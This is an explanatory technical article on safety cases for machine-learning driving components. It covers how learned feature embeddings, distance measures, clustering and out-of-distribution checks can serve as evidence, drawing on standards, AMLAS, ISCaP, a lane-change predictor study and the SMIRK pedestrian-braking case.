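# Safety Arguments for Machine-Learning Driving Components Based on Learned Feature Embeddings

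## The driving component, the safety case and the embedding

A feature embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input shortly before it produces its output. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists, whether the network recognises objects in camera images or forecasts the movements of nearby cars. Engineers have proposed using these lists as evidence that an automated car is safe. An embedding might help them choose between networks, show that their data represent the roads the car will drive on, or detect unfamiliar inputs while the car is moving. The value of this evidence depends on where the network sits in the car and on what safety engineers accept as a justification.

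### The driving chain

Most automated driving systems split driving into stages. Cameras, radars and laser scanners sense the surroundings. The perception component turns their data into lane markings, free space and a list of objects with positions and speeds. The prediction component forecasts what the road users on that list will do next, the planning component picks a path, and controllers convert the path into steering and braking. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe much the same chain as sense, understand, decide and act in their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

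Errors in one component affect the components that follow. A prediction component usually takes the object list as given, so if the perception component has missed a motorcycle, the prediction component cannot forecast its path. Evidence about a prediction component therefore depends on the assumption that the earlier stages worked correctly.

Some designers replace the stages with a single network trained to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) advised against this end-to-end approach for safety-critical software in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. The parts inside such a network emerge in training, and a slightly different training set can rearrange them, so an assessor has no stable component to examine. An end-to-end network also has embeddings, but a separate prediction component has its own task with right and wrong answers, so an engineer can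 at least say which situations its embedding should keep apart.

### Software without a specification

Engineers train a learned component instead of writing down the rule it follows. They collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, choose a type of network, and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the network's parameters (often hundreds of thousands) until its outputs match the correct ones on most of the pairs.

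This fits badly with how the car industry establishes that software is safe. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows the V-model. On the left arm of the V, engineers identify hazards, derive safety goals, break the goals into software requirements, and refine the requirements into a design and then code. On the right arm, they test each level against the requirements on the opposite side. This works only if the requirements describe the behaviour completely, and Salay and colleagues pointed out that a training set never does. They asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A developer can write down parts of it, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject false detections. But no list of such conditions picks out all pedestrians and nothing else, which is a large part of why engineers use machine learning.

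The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US research agenda, still treats the training examples as the component's specification, which is inevitably incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which the right output for an input between known examples should lie between the known outputs. "Between" is hard to define for raw pixels, because moving the camera by a hand's breadth changes nearly all of them, but an embedding offers one possible definition.

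Training is also unstable. Salay and colleagues note that repeating it on the same data may produce a quite different network. The embedding will then differ too, so any evidence an engineer draws from an embedding holds only for one trained network, and the engineer has to produce it again when the team retrains.

For functions such as perception, Salay and colleagues recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification of a learned component. They would instead require a specification of the training set and a measure of its coverage of the operating domain. They doubted that better data alone could make the error rate low enough for the most safety-critical functions. For those, they also wanted some fault tolerance around the component, such as a second recogniser trained on other data, whose disagreement with the first would reveal a failure.

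### Validation and the safety case

Verification checks a component against its written requirements, while validation checks whether it does what its intended use requires. The software engineer Barry Boehm put the difference as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" For a component that predicts lane changes, verification might confirm that it answers within a tenth of a second and that its probabilities add up to one. Embedding evidence is part of validation, which has to show that the component's forecasts are good enough for a car to act on in real traffic. There is no complete checklist for showing this.

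When a checklist is not enough, engineers use a safety case, also known as an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of safety requirements, evidence, and the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the requirements. Hodge and colleagues describe how it applies to a single learned component. Analysts work out how the component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements for it, and the developers then have to show that it meets them in the intended environment. The argument also needs updating, because the environment changes after the cars are on the road.

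Safety cases have recently gained regulatory weight. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which include a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a safety case is central to the new regulation and that the manufacturer must demonstrate safety. Standards and argument patterns differ in how they structure a safety case, but all of them need evidence to support the lowest-level claims.

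### The operating domain and the training data

For an automated car, the "stated use" is mainly its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry that takes its definition from the engineering body SAE, mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. For example, an ODD might be German motorways, by day or night, in any weather short of heavy snow.

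It is tempting to suppose that an input from inside the ODD is an input the network can handle. Hodge and colleagues show why this is wrong with a picture of nested regions. The whole, W, is everything the system could possibly meet. Inside W lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the portion of the ODD that the trained model adequately represents, and within M there are holes, marked B, where the model fails because of the way it was built or trained. They take a traffic-sign detector for the European market as their example:

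- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. Nobody claimed that the detector would work on it.
- A rare European sign, found in only a few training images, may lie inside C but outside M. The safety case covers it and the model does not.
- A hole of type B appears when developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, and the resulting model happens not to have learned a particular sign.

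These problems need different remedies. If the car has left its ODD, it should stop or hand over control. The developers need more data for the rare sign, and they may need to change the model or its training to fix the hole. Checking that the car is within its ODD also doesn't establish that what it sees is familiar. Satellite positioning and a clock can confirm that a car is on a permitted motorway in daylight even when its cameras are pointed at a type of vehicle absent from the training data. The National Academies make the same point about what they call open worlds, where new kinds of object keep appearing inside the operating domain.

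M can also extend outside C, although the York diagram doesn't allow for this because it draws M inside C. If developers add French recordings to the training set of a car licensed only for Germany, the network will be able to handle roads where the car must not drive.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used in two senses. In the narrower sense, an OOD input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained, whether or not it lies inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for departures from the ODD. A measure of how far an input lies from the training data relates to the narrower sense, that is, to the edge of M. It may not detect a departure from the ODD, and it may miss a hole of type B, because the training set can contain many examples of the sign that the model gets wrong.

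### Embeddings as evidence

Oliver De Candido's 2023 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, names embeddings as a kind of validation safety argument. Other researchers had sketched safety cases for learned driving functions, but De Candido noted that they had not said how to produce the evidence. The dissertation supplies some of this evidence from the network's feature embeddings, the statistics of the driving datasets, and the design of the algorithm. De Candido calls this approach "validation by diversity". The part on embeddings originated in a 2020 conference paper that De Candido wrote with five colleagues.

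Networks of different design can score almost equally well on test data yet arrange the same inputs quite differently inside. The argument is that accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose among them for a safety-critical function. An engineer should also examine the embeddings and prefer a network that places similar situations close together and dangerous opposites, such as a car about to move left and a car about to move right, far apart. De Candido calls such an embedding meaningful and proposes to test for it by clustering and plotting. The argument depends on the premise that a meaningful embedding makes a component safer, which a sceptical assessor will challenge first. The evidence is also diverse only in its methods, which all draw on the same two collections of motorway recordings, so a situation that never occurs in the recordings is missing from every strand of the evidence.

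What, exactly, is the embedding? A network of this sort is a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Call the input X. De Candido defines a function, feat, that runs X through every layer except the last and returns the vector of numbers z = feat(X). This z is the embedding. The last layer gives each class k a score wₖ·z + bₖ, where the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come from training, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

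pₖ = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

The scores are linear in z, so the boundary between any two classes in the embedding space is flat. Any nonlinear transformation needed to separate the classes must therefore happen in the earlier layers. The next-to-last layer is useful to examine because only one weighted sum remains after it. A network can classify accurately without forming compact clusters, because a class can be elongated or split into separate clumps and still lie entirely on the correct side of every boundary.

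An embedding also leaves out information about the input. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy", meaning that they represent only the aspects of an input that the training task requires. Two inputs that differ in a way that didn't matter during training may have nearly the same embedding, even if the difference matters on the road. For camera images, engineers can instead take the embedding from a foundation-model encoder, a large network pre-trained on broad data and used only to turn images into embeddings. This encoder may retain more of the image, but it can't show how the car's own perception network represents that image.

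### Three distances

To call two embeddings "close" one needs a distance, and there are three in common use.

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the ordinary straight-line one, √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²). The cosine distance, 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the centre μ of a group in units of the group's own spread. Its square is

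(a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and that those of one class are centred on (4, 4). The first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an embedding from the centre is then its first coordinate's offset from the centre squared and divided by 4, plus its second coordinate's offset squared and divided by 0.25.

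| Embedding | Offset from the centre | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| (4, 6) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.02 | 16 |
| (8, 8) | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 0 | 68 |

The offsets (2, 0) and (0, 2) from the centre give the same Euclidean distance and the same cosine distance. Yet an embedding at (6, 4) is only one standard deviation from the centre, which is quite ordinary for this class, whereas one at (4, 6) is four standard deviations away. The point (8, 8) is the farthest by the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, but its cosine distance is zero because it lies in the same direction from the origin as the centre. The three distances measure different things and none is the correct one, so a safety argument that relies on "distance in the embedding space" has to name the distance. It should also state whether the figure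 is squared. De Candido's formulas use squares for both the Euclidean and the Mahalanobis distance, so a threshold of 4 there corresponds to an unsquared distance of 2.

A theoretical argument supports using the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the embeddings of each class k follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean μₖ, and all classes share one covariance matrix S. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each class given z then has the softmax form above, with wₖ = S⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ, where πₖ is the share of class k in the data. The last layer of the network thus has the same form as the best possible classifier for Gaussian classes, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. De Candido reasonably takes this as a motivation, but it does not prove that the embeddings are Gaussian, because a softmax can also work well on classes that are far from Gaussian. An engineer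 still has to check how the embeddings are distributed.

The covariance matrix S must also be estimated, and for an embedding of 100 numbers it has 5,050 distinct entries. De Candido estimates a single matrix from all the training embeddings, measuring their spread around the overall mean rather than each class's mean. This spread includes the gaps between classes, so a step in a direction that separates the classes counts for less than it would if S described only the scatter within them.

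### The lane-change task

De Candido tested these ideas on one prediction problem. A network uses two seconds of tracked motion to predict whether a nearby car on a motorway will change lanes, in which direction, and how soon. The car using the network can brake gently to make room if the prediction is early and correct, but a wrong prediction may cause it to brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

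The recordings come from two public collections, highD and NGSIM. For highD, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (*The highD Dataset*, 2018) flew a drone beside German motorways at six sites around Cologne and filmed stretches of about 420 metres at 25 frames a second. In 16.5 hours of video they tracked 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. For NGSIM, the US Department of Transportation filmed traffic from the tops of tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. The two NGSIM highway sites, both in California, yielded 90 minutes of recordings. The raw NGSIM tracks contain known errors, including collisions that never took place and physically implausible accelerations. De Candido trained the networks for the embedding study on highD alone, and used NGSIM to examine how two driving datasets differ.

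De Candido made the training examples from vehicles that the drone had in view for at least 150 frames, or six seconds, before the manoeuvre, and cut those six seconds into three two-second windows. The windows before a left change are labelled L3, L2 and L1, with L1 the last before the change. R3, R2 and R1 are the equivalent labels for right changes, and K means keeping the lane. The seven classes are ordered L1, L2, L3, K, R3, R2, R1, from "left change soon" through "keep lane" to "right change soon". Because the six seconds end with the manoeuvre and the network needs a whole window to make a prediction, a correct L1 arrives at about the moment of the lane change, a correct L2 about two seconds before it, and a correct L3 about four.

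Each frame of a window contains ten measurements. Four are the vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road. The other six are distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes to either side. Where there is no such vehicle, the distance is set to a large default value, such as 200 metres. De Candido left out the distances to the lane markings, although the recordings would have allowed their use. Each input is a table of 10 by 50 numbers. The network condenses these 500 numbers into an embedding of 100, and the last layer reduces the embedding to seven scores.

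Ten network architectures competed:

- one fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next;
- six convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the time axis. They come in three types, each in one version that mixes the ten measurements from the start and another that first processes them separately;
- two recurrent networks, which read the window frame by frame and keep a running memory (an LSTM and a GRU, after their types of memory cell);
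- one transformer, which uses attention to weigh the parts of the window against one another.

The GRU has about 34,000 parameters, the convolutional and fully connected networks have around 370,000 to 380,000, and the transformer has about 684,000. All ten networks produce an embedding of the same length, which makes comparison easier.

After balancing the classes, De Candido had 21,854 samples and split them 80/20 into 17,483 for training and 4,371 for testing. De Candido trained all the networks with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the correct class, and averaged the results over ten folds of cross-validation.

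This set-up is easier than real driving in ways that matter for a safety argument. Balancing gives lane keeping the same weight as each of the other six classes, but in real traffic nearly every car is keeping its lane nearly all the time, so the share of correct answers on the test set does not translate into a rate of false alarms per hour. De Candido cut the manoeuvres into windows before splitting the data. Unless the split kept the windows of one manoeuvre together, a network may have been trained on L3 and L2 from a lane change and then tested on L1 from the same one. The tracks are also cleaner than any a car could produce. The drone films from above, where vehicles do not hide one another, and Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each track using all of its detections, including later ones that a car on the road would not yet have.

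An ODD can also extend well beyond the conditions in the recordings. Krajewski and colleagues recorded only in sunny, windless weather between eight in the morning and five in the afternoon. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracts test scenarios from highD to match the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which then applied at up to 60 km/h, but highD consists mainly of faster traffic. The ODD of a lane-change predictor meant for German motorways at all hours includes rain, darkness and traffic jams, which are largely or wholly absent from the training data, and a test set drawn from the same sixty recordings will not reveal the gap.

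## Stating the safety claim and placing the embedding evidence

In a safety argument for a lane-change predictor, it is better to start with what the car must not do, work out what that requires of the predictor, and only then ask where its embeddings could help. An engineer can plot a trained predictor's embeddings in an afternoon, but one who starts with the plots tends to claim whatever they support.

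### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by faults, such as a software bug or a broken circuit. A learned component can cause a hazard without any fault, for example when the code runs as designed but the network fails to detect a pedestrian. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, explains the standard's underlying model, in which a triggering condition on the road exposes a hidden weakness in the function. Developers set acceptance criteria for each safety goal, such as a tolerable accident rate. They then look for as many triggering conditions as they can, make the car safe under them, and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough.

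ISO/PAS 8800 builds on this model for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation in April 2023. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) list it among the first standards on AI and safety, together with UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. They report that both require developers to compile an assurance argument, and that ISO/PAS 8800 outlines one in an annex. They also describe safety performance indicators, which developers keep measuring after release to see whether a claim still holds. For a system that detects people, an indicator could count how often the system misses a person in five consecutive frames.

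Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements but leave each developer to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. Neither they nor Locherer and colleagues report any requirement about embeddings. An engineer therefore can't cite a standard as the reason for accepting a clustering score, and must justify the score in the safety argument itself.

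### From the car to the predictor

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which comes from the University of York, is a process for building the argument alongside the component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements of the whole car from its hazard analysis and decide what part the learned component has to play in meeting them.
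2. Requirements. They translate that part into requirements against which they can test a learned model, and show that the translation has lost nothing.
3. Data. They state what the training, test and verification data must contain, and then collect the data.
4. Learning. They choose a type of network, train it and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verification. They test the model on data that had no influence on its training.
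6. Deployment. They install the component in the car and check that the car still meets the requirements from which they started.

Each stage adds a piece of argument that follows a reusable pattern. Engineers draw the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which goals (claims) branch into smaller goals until each is supported by a solution (a piece of evidence). Strategies explain the branching, and attached notes record the context and assumptions. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, the engineers may return to stage 2 to revise the requirements and to stage 3 to get more data.

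Scoping comes first because the effect of an error depends on where it happens. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector that recognises a sign correctly but gets its location wrong. On a motorway, this error might make a car stop abruptly on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

For the lane-change task, the vehicle-level goal could be that the automated car does not collide with a vehicle that moves into its lane. Scoped to the predictor, this goal becomes a requirement to warn the planner in time. A measurable version might be that, in a stated share of cases, the predictor reports the correct direction at least two seconds before a car moves into the automated car's lane on a motorway within the ODD, and that it raises no more than a stated number of false warnings per hour. The required share and the false-warning limit must be derived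 from the risk allowed for the whole car, which requires relating the predictor's errors to crashes.

### Linking errors to crashes

Many published safety cases have a claim about crashes at the top and a test score for the network at the bottom, with no calculation to connect the two. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) devised a template that connects them for perception components, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Every step inside the argument is a deduction with a formula. The argument generalises from samples only at the lowest claims, which the test results support.

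The template starts from the probability that, at a randomly chosen frame of driving, the car is in a crash that a perception error caused. Engineers split this probability over the hazardous scenarios in the car's hazard analysis. For each scenario i they determine which sequences of errors could lead to a crash, and then they bound three quantities:

P(crash) ≤ r + Σᵢ cᵢ · mᵢ · eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the probability that a frame ends such a scenario, mᵢ is the probability that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs during the scenario, and cᵢ is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The remainder r covers everything the hazard analysis missed. Only mᵢ depends directly on the learned component. Engineers divide it further by conditions that make perception harder without changing the driving, such as rain or crowding, then express it in terms of the error rate on single frames.

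In the worked example, a car in a small city approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-scanner detector called PointPillars that runs at ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or about five frames, is enough to cause a crash. The car's software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash would require at least 14 misses during the approach. On test frames from the public KITTI dataset, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 4.5% of the time in crowded ones. Salay and colleagues added a margin for sampling error, treated the misses as independent, and calculated a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for this one scenario.

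They assumed one such approach every 500 metres, so the bound allows a crash about every 5,000 kilometres. Nearly 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better there. Only 67 of the test frames were crowded, which made the margin for error very wide, so testing on more crowded frames could lower the bound without any change to the detector. The bound may also be too low, because it assumes that misses are independent. As Salay and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, which makes 14 misses almost as likely as one.

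The same reasoning applies to the lane-change task, with wrong predictions in place of perception errors. Suppose a slower car pulls in from the right, and the automated car needs two seconds' warning to brake gently. A predictor that outputs K (keep lane) in both the L3 and the L2 window has made a dangerous error. If it outputs L3 where L2 is correct, the direction is right and the warning still arrives, but this lowers classification accuracy as much as any other error. The useful measure is the share of manoeuvres without a timely warning. An accuracy of 91% over single windows does not determine that share, because the wrong windows may be spread over many manoeuvres or concentrated in a few.

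An embedding does not yield an error rate, so it can't replace any number in this calculation. It can support the assumptions behind the numbers, for example that the test frames represent the road, or that the engineers have found the unusual cars and tested them separately.

### Four sub-claims and what would defeat them

Embeddings could support four sub-claims in such an argument:

- The network is a good choice (AMLAS stage 4). The evidence is that its embeddings group similar situations together.
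- The data suffice (stage 3). The evidence is that the embeddings of the samples fill the space without large gaps.
- The road resembles the test data (stages 5 and 6). The evidence is a statistical comparison between embeddings from the two.
- A monitor catches the rest (stage 6). The evidence is the share of wrong outputs that it flags because their embeddings lie far from the training data.

Each sub-claim needs an inference from the embedding to safety. Safety engineers call a fact that would break such an inference a defeater, and defeaters are worth listing before any testing begins.

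An engineer who chooses a network because its embeddings form tidier groups is inferring that it will make fewer dangerous errors on new inputs. That inference would fail if the engineer trained many networks and found no relation between tidiness and dangerous errors. It would also fail if a second training run reversed the ranking, because the first result would then reflect chance in training rather than the architecture.

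For the data to suffice, the filled regions of the embedding space must correspond to parts of the ODD that the component can handle. This correspondence fails when the network gives different situations the same embedding. The ten measurements in the lane-change task do not include the weather, so a manoeuvre on a wet road can have the same embedding as one on a dry road, and the space may look full even if no data were recorded in rain.

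An error rate measured on test data is an average over a mixture of situations, so it may not hold on the road if the mixture there is different. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* stresses that nobody can fully describe the mixture a car will meet. The embedding argument is that if embeddings from the road and the test set have the same distribution, the measured error rate also applies on the road. This argument can fail because the same motion can mean different things in different places. If drivers in one country drift sideways only before a lane change, and drivers in another do so out of habit, the embeddings may match while the correct answers differ. Comparing distributions may also miss rare dangerous cases, because there may be too few of them to shift the distribution noticeably.

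A monitor may detect unfamiliar inputs very well and still have little effect on the failure rate. To prevent failures, it has to flag the inputs on which the component is wrong, early enough for the car to respond safely. It will miss errors on familiar inputs, and flagging an error does not help if the car's response is more dangerous than the error. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes further difficulties with the evidence: engineers lack a precise definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such inputs are too rare to measure easily, and it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or some other weakness caused a given error.

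The four sub-claims also depend on one another if they all use the same embedding. If the network ignores some feature of its input, that single flaw may make the groups look tidy, the data look complete and the road look familiar, and the monitor may raise no alarm. An assessor should therefore not count these as four independent successes. Engineers can reduce the dependence by taking some of the evidence from another source, such as the raw measurements or a foundation-model encoder.

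### Why anyone should believe the evidence

A safety case can be complete and still rest on weak evidence. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues therefore add confidence arguments, which give reasons to believe that a piece of evidence supports its claim. They identify six places where the case for a learned component needs one. Two concern the wider system: the assumptions about the ODD and the neighbouring components, and the performance the system requires of the component. The other four are the choice of model and training process, the training data, the test data, and the test results.

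They describe the component's duty as a contract. Whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. A piece of evidence is a function E that takes a sample s of inputs and returns a number. It supports the claim if, for inputs that satisfy A,

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ P(M(i) satisfies G) > required performance

The confidence argument has to justify the arrow, and this comes down to four questions:

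- Could this sample reveal the faults that matter?
- Does it represent the inputs that the component will meet?
- Does a better measurement go with better performance?
- Does the result extend to inputs outside the sample, including those that fail for reasons nobody knows about?

Burton and colleagues searched a pedestrian-recognition network for feature maps, the grids of values that inner layers compute, that responded to the lower half of the body. On 383 test images from Munich, the ten maps they report were active for 80 to 85% of visible lower bodies. When the researchers masked the lower half of each pedestrian, the figure dropped to between 5 and 25%. A count of false detections and misses would not have revealed this reliance on legs, and they concluded that they should re-examine whether the test data could expose faults with half-hidden pedestrians. Here the evidence from inside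 the network counted against the safety case. Such evidence may be most dependable when used this way, since a weakness found in one sample is real whether or not the sample represents real road conditions.

Evidence in favour is harder to defend, as one of De Candido's results shows. The LSTM and a convolutional network that first processes the ten measurements separately each classified 91.3% of the test windows correctly. De Candido sorted the test embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, and compared the clusters with the true classes. With seven clusters, those from the recurrent networks, including the LSTM, matched the classes best. The convolutional networks that process the measurements separately scored lower than the others for every number of clusters. Since the two networks are equally accurate, an engineer might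 choose the LSTM on this evidence.

The clustering score falls if the network confuses imminent left and right lane changes, so it can reveal a serious fault. But it also falls if the network confuses lane keeping with lane changes that are four seconds away, which is less serious, and a handful of dangerous windows among 4,371 would barely change it. The sample represents sunny German motorways, with artificially balanced classes. The two networks differ in clustering but not in accuracy, so they do little to support a link between better clustering and better performance. De Candido also suggests that k-means may not suit the embeddings of the lower-scoring networks. No formula converts a clustering score into a rate of missed lane changes.

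So an engineer could reasonably use the result to choose between two networks that both meet the requirement, but not to help show that either one meets it. To support a stronger claim, the engineer would have to train many networks, rank them by clustering, and check whether the higher-ranked ones miss fewer dangerous lane changes on recordings from other roads.

### A published case: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS through all six stages and published the complete safety case. Their system, SMIRK, brakes automatically for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. They limited its ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even for this very small ODD, the process required 34 separate documents and other items of evidence.

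The vehicle-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, although the driver can still brake. Braking when no pedestrian is there can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. From this requirement, the team derived two more for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. These led to numerical limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

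The out-of-distribution check supports the "only if" part of the claim. When the radar finds an object on a collision course, the YOLOv5 detector network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the image goes through the check and then a set of common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. SMIRK brakes if the combined result is confident enough. The check can therefore only prevent braking. It may reduce ghost braking, but it can't make SMIRK brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, and it adds another miss each time it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian.

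The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers (1,024 here) and then rebuilds the image from that list. The team trained it on the same images as the detector. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so SMIRK treats an image as unfamiliar if the mean squared error of the copy exceeds 0.004. Once the check rejects an object, later frames cannot reverse the rejection.

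A separate group of engineers tested the system on 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in development.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

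The autoencoder brought false positives under the limit, which the detector could not do alone, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians almost 18-fold. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the results for five-frame sequences met only the looser limit in the test report.

Of the 2,762 extra misses across the whole test set, 2,546 involve adult men, and the only adult man in these images is a road worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder presumably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The detector alone recognised him almost every time. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. Each pedestrian appeared in the same 616 scripted scenarios, so the road worker should account for about a third of the images at that range, which puts his miss rate above 8%. The average of 3.2%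 meets the 7% limit even though the rate for this kind of pedestrian exceeds it.

The road worker is within the ODD but not in the training data. The right response to him would have been to brake despite the unfamiliar input, or at least to slow down. Tests of the complete system did not expose the problem, because SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the road worker.

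The evidence on ghost braking is limited in a different way, because the unfamiliar objects in the tests were cubes, cones, pyramids and spheres. The complete system never braked for one, but real roads have objects such as dogs, prams and billboards. Borg and colleagues name the limited validity of simulated negative examples as one of their three main lessons.

This evidence differs from a distance between embeddings because the autoencoder is a separate network and measures error in the pixels of the rebuilt image. It can therefore reject an image that the detector handles well, as it did with the road worker, and it may accept a strange object that is easy to rebuild. A distance in the detector's own embedding space would measure how unusual the image is to the detector. That distance might not have changed with the work clothes if they made no difference to recognising a person, but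 it would also miss differences that the detector misses. SMIRK's test results don't show which approach is safer, because the team did not measure embedding distances, not even between the autoencoder's own lists of 1,024 numbers.

### When perception and prediction merge

SMIRK's detector and the lane-change predictor both have outputs that an engineer can mark as right or wrong. Vision-language-action (VLA) models don't split driving into components like these. They take camera images and ordinary-language instructions and produce driving actions with an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument patterns for such systems and applies them to SimLingo, a camera-only VLA driver that runs in the CARLA simulator.

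Their main concern is that a passenger might give a dangerous instruction, such as telling the car to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it. The usual hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", in which the car follows a harmless instruction. They then derived two patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They divide the claims by driving situation, such as an intersection, a lane change or overtaking. Both patterns are necessary, like the two halves of SMIRK's "if and only if", because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless.

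Yu and colleagues' analysis of SimLingo covers five functions, including correct processing of the camera image but not forecasting what other road users will do. ISCaP would be hard to apply to a system like SimLingo, which has no separate object list in which to count missed cars. Yu and colleagues do not discuss embeddings or out-of-distribution checks, and they leave patterns for inconsistent perception and for uncertainty to future work.

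An engineer could still read an embedding from one of the model's inner layers, but the embedding should now distinguish combinations of scene and instruction. If told to overtake, the model should do so when the oncoming lane is empty but not when a lorry is approaching. The instruction is the same in both cases and most of the image may be too, so an embedding useful for safety would have to separate them based on a few pixels.

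## Checking that the embedding separates the situations that matter

The sub-claim that a network is a good choice needs evidence that its embedding keeps different driving situations apart. De Candido gives a procedure for measuring this. It is harder to show that a well-separated embedding makes dangerous errors less likely. Several results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question.

### The component's own layer or an outside encoder

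An engineer can read embeddings from an inner layer of the component or compute them with a separate encoder trained on other data. The component's own layer shows what the component uses. If cars about to move left and cars about to move right have almost the same embedding in that layer, the last layer can't easily separate them, because it only computes weighted sums. A separate encoder can't reveal this fault, because it may separate the two situations perfectly even when the component confuses them.

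The component's own layer doesn't contain information the component has discarded, such as whether the road was wet, but an outside encoder may still capture it. The own layer is therefore the right place to test a claim about the component, while an outside encoder is more useful for a claim about the data.

A general-purpose encoder and the trained network's own layer also miss different things. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared them on eight image collections, none of which shows driving. DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, was much better at detecting images of an entirely different kind, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on tissue slides. It was worse than the network's own layer at detecting a new class from the same collection, such as an unfamiliar type of tissue, though neither did well at this.

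An image encoder cannot be used for the lane-change task because the input is a table of motion measurements. An independent check would have to use the raw measurements, or a second network trained on the same tracks for a different purpose. De Candido instead uses the predictor's own next-to-last layer.

### From embeddings to clusters

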